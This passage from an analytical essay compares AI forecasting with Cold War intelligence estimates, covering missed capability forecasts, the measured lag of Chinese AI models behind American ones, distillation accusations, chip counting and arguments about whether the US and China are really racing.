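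The worst forecast was in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but it took 21 months. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, for a Brier penalty of 0.86 out of a possible 1. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

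Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since nobody knew whether this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, an equal advance later will take it from 10 to 20 per cent, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect 12.

In 1948 the CIA's analysts also allowed for a slowdown that did not come, when they estimated the Soviet timetable for the bomb by adding three years to the American one. But the Soviets were hiding their work, whereas AI developers publish many of their results, so secrecy explains much less of the error in AI forecasts.

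These misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests, because one event, the speed-up of 2024, would have made nearly all of the forecasts too slow. Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most of the other tests. An earlier survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, and their answers looked "just right" overall six years later, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

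The company leaders may have done well because they had seen models that the public had not. Or they may predict early dates for everything, which looks like skill when progress is fast. The US Air Force also tended to predict early dates, and it was right about the first Chinese bomb but wrong about Soviet missiles. The period Todd covers contains no slowdown, so we can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

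### How far China trails

The claim that China is two years behind in AI may mean either that its best model today is as good as the best American model of two years ago, or that China will need two more years to reach today's American level. Only the second is an estimate of when China will reach a given capability, and the two figures are the same only if the gap stays constant.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026).

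The table below treats four estimates as forecasts of how long China would need to match the American models of the day.

| Made | Source | Estimated lag | Date implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joseph Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba | Possibly two years | April 2026 | Matched by January 2025 |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years | May 2026 to May 2027 | Matched by January 2025 |
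| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Three to six months | September to December 2025 | Just short in early December 2025 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About eight months | December 2026 | Not yet known |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of mid-2024, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores 139. Tsai's and Schmidt's dates were therefore at least 15 months too late. Tsai's mistake is more surprising, because Alibaba was building some of the Chinese models. Schmidt said in December 2024 that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, and that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

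Sacks's estimate was close. The best American model in June 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 146.8, and the best Chinese score by early December was 145.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If Sacks was describing the gap at the time, he was also about right, since DeepSeek's best model that May scored almost exactly the same as an American model released three months earlier.

### Why the current estimates disagree

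In 2026, several ways of measuring the gap between US and Chinese AI gave very different results. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

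A small percentage gap in test scores can still mean a long delay. If the best American score rises by 1 per cent a month, a 6 per cent gap is a lag of six months, but only two months if the score rises by 3 per cent a month. The percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy, because two models that both score nearly 100 can differ only slightly, however unequal their abilities.

The choice of test matters even more. In June a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software largely on its own. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Four days later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2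 per cent on tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattacks and a company choosing a coding tool could reasonably disagree about whether China had caught up.

Even on a single test, the estimated lag in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind if the analyst counts from the January model, five if she counts from the July model, and eight if she draws a straight line between the two American scores and counts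 from April, when the line reaches 105.

Some of the sources also have an interest in the result. DeepSeek presented its new model in April as roughly on a par with current rivals, but the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Private tests are better evidence because a developer cannot have trained a model on the answers. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, but its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's independent average of seven.

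Estimates of the lag tend to be shorter for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Mozilla reported the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that American restrictions might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, though it is too early to assess that forecast.

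All of these figures compare released models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, the real gap is wider than the published one.

### The J-20 and the glide test of 2021

American officials had already underestimated Chinese military technology twice in recent years. In July 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters, the most advanced stealthy type, by 2020. China flew one, the J-20, in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and had it in service by 2017, at least three years earlier than projected.

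In the summer of 2021, China launched a weapon that flew around the world and then released a hypersonic glider, which steered through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In October, the Financial Times reported that the test had surprised American intelligence. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Nobody has published an American estimate of when such a test would come, so the surprise cannot be measured in years. American analysts already knew that China had hypersonic gliders, but they seem not to have expected China to combine one with a flight into orbit.

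People remember these two cases because they were surprises. The cases do not show that Washington always underestimates China, since US forecasts of China's first intercontinental missile were years too early.

### DeepSeek and distillation

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, a model trained to reason through a problem step by step. R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value in a day.

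Investors were reacting partly to the cost. DeepSeek had said that it spent $5.6 million on training V3, the model underneath R1. That figure covered only the final training run, not the research that came before it. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also called the figure misleading because it did not include the true cost of data that DeepSeek had taken from American models.

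In this technique, called distillation, developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to their questions. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of sending American models millions of requests, often through resellers that hid the requests' origin. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work.

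The agencies' evidence is weakest for the original R1, the model that caused the shock. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy, is not on the list. DeepSeek may have used older models such as GPT-4o for the original R1, but the list does not show that it learned to build a reasoning model by distilling American ones.

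The case is stronger for later models. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents published by AsiaOne, found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

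An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence cannot settle this disagreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Request counts show how much Chinese companies copied, but not how good their models would have been without distillation.

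One test would be whether the gap widens when American companies block the copying. But Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales in November 2026, while the crackdown on distillation was under way. If Chinese models now fall further behind, each side could attribute the change to a different restriction.

Whether distillation will continue matters more to a forecast of China's progress than whether it is fair. The CIA made its forecast of the first Soviet bomb worse by dismissing the possibility that spies had helped. An analyst today could give two estimates of China's lag, with the longer one assuming that China can no longer query the best American models.

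### Chips as fissile material

Nuclear analysts start by counting a rival's fissile material, and several writers have proposed treating AI chips similarly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should know where the most advanced chips are and keep them from dangerous groups, as they do with enriched uranium. They argue that both are hard to make, and that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than algorithms or data.

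The supply chain supports the comparison. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that one firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. It also suggests that chips could be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them.

The comparison has a serious weakness for estimating dates, though. About 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little from year to year, but there is no similarly stable figure for the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-4 and that DeepSeek used about 4 trillion trillion, roughly a fifth as many, to train R1. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023, and R1 scored 139 less than two years later.

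Companies with similar technology also get very different results from their computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu topped a coding ranking the following summer, which an analyst would not have expected from spending alone.

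Chips are also hard to count. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. Suppose an analyst counts 100,000 chips in a country, but its companies have smuggled in another 20,000 and rent 30,000 abroad. If better methods then double what each chip can achieve, the country has the equivalent of 300,000 chips, three times the analyst's figure. Distillation adds to the error, because a model trained on another model's answers gains some of the benefit of the computing power used to train that other model.

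In 1947 American analysts relied on an estimate of Soviet uranium ore that was far too low, and explained away the calcium orders that contradicted it. AI analysts could make the same mistake if they trust counts of a country's chips more than the models it is releasing.

Chip counts are still useful to analysts. American companies have had far more computing power than Chinese ones, and they built every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. More chips also let a developer run more experiments and serve more users. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how widely a country could use AI than to when it will first build a model of a given quality. Similarly, the Soviet Union's supply of uranium ore limited how many bombs it could build more than it delayed the first one.

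### Rapid advance and nuclear breakout

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry about AI systems that can do AI research. A developer with such systems might use them to build better ones, which would build better ones still, until its rivals could no longer catch up. The three expect that governments would sabotage a rival's project before it got that far. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The reasoning resembles the case for attacking a state close to nuclear breakout, since in both cases a government fears it will have too little time to respond once the last stage begins.

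A measured lag would be a poor guide to such an event. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and AI systems that do research suddenly make its work five times faster, while its rival's pace stays the same. In six months the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes six, so the lead grows from seven months to 31. If the rival can copy the leader's models or gets similar AI systems of its own a few months later, much of that lead could disappear.

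Analysts can calculate nuclear breakout time from quantities that inspectors measure, but they would have to guess the equivalent quantities for AI. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, or how quickly a shortage of chips would then slow that progress. A government that planned an attack around an AI breakout date would be relying on a much weaker estimate than any it has had of Iran's nuclear breakout time.

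The warning signs would also be different. Iran had to decide to enrich its uranium further, and inspectors had a good chance of noticing if it did. AI companies have already decided to develop AI as fast as they can, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether its computers are serving customers or being used to develop the next AI model.

### "Are you really in a race?"

American scientists built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German project that barely existed. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, warns that AI researchers could repeat the mistake. Belfield also cites the missile gap of the late 1950s and the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and it built the largest biological weapons programme in history,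 although the Americans had destroyed their own.

Belfield fears that well-meaning experts will one day support a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) because they think China is about to build it first. If the programme took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, 0.4 per cent, it would cost about $84 billion a year. If China were not racing, the programme would mainly bring forward a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe. Belfield wants governments to check first whether China is racing, by tracking computing power and public spending and by watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also warns that secrecy lets false beliefs about a rival persist, because it keeps critics from seeing the evidence.

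One objection to the essay was that it relied on hindsight, because in 1942 even a small chance of a German bomb justified the project. Belfield accepts this for the early years, but points out that the Americans did not slow down when they learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb, or in 1961 that the Soviets had fewer missiles than feared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after hearing that there was no German bomb to deter.

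Another reader objected that Belfield had picked cases that fitted the argument and mentioned only in passing the first Soviet bomb, where the Americans underestimated their rival. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. That is a fair defence, but it means the essay gives readers a reason to check whether a rival is racing without giving them grounds to expect that it isn't.

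The Allies had to search Strasbourg for letters to learn how little progress the Germans had made on an atomic bomb, but anyone can now download a Chinese model and test it. Such tests show that Chinese companies are serious competitors, months behind the leaders, but not that the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt to build general intelligence first. In official documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories. This suggests a different priority, though a government short of chips might encourage distillation whatever its priority was.

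Distillation also gives Belfield's side an argument that the essay did not make. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American models, as Washington believes, an American sprint would speed up China as well, unless American companies kept their new models secret or stopped the copying.
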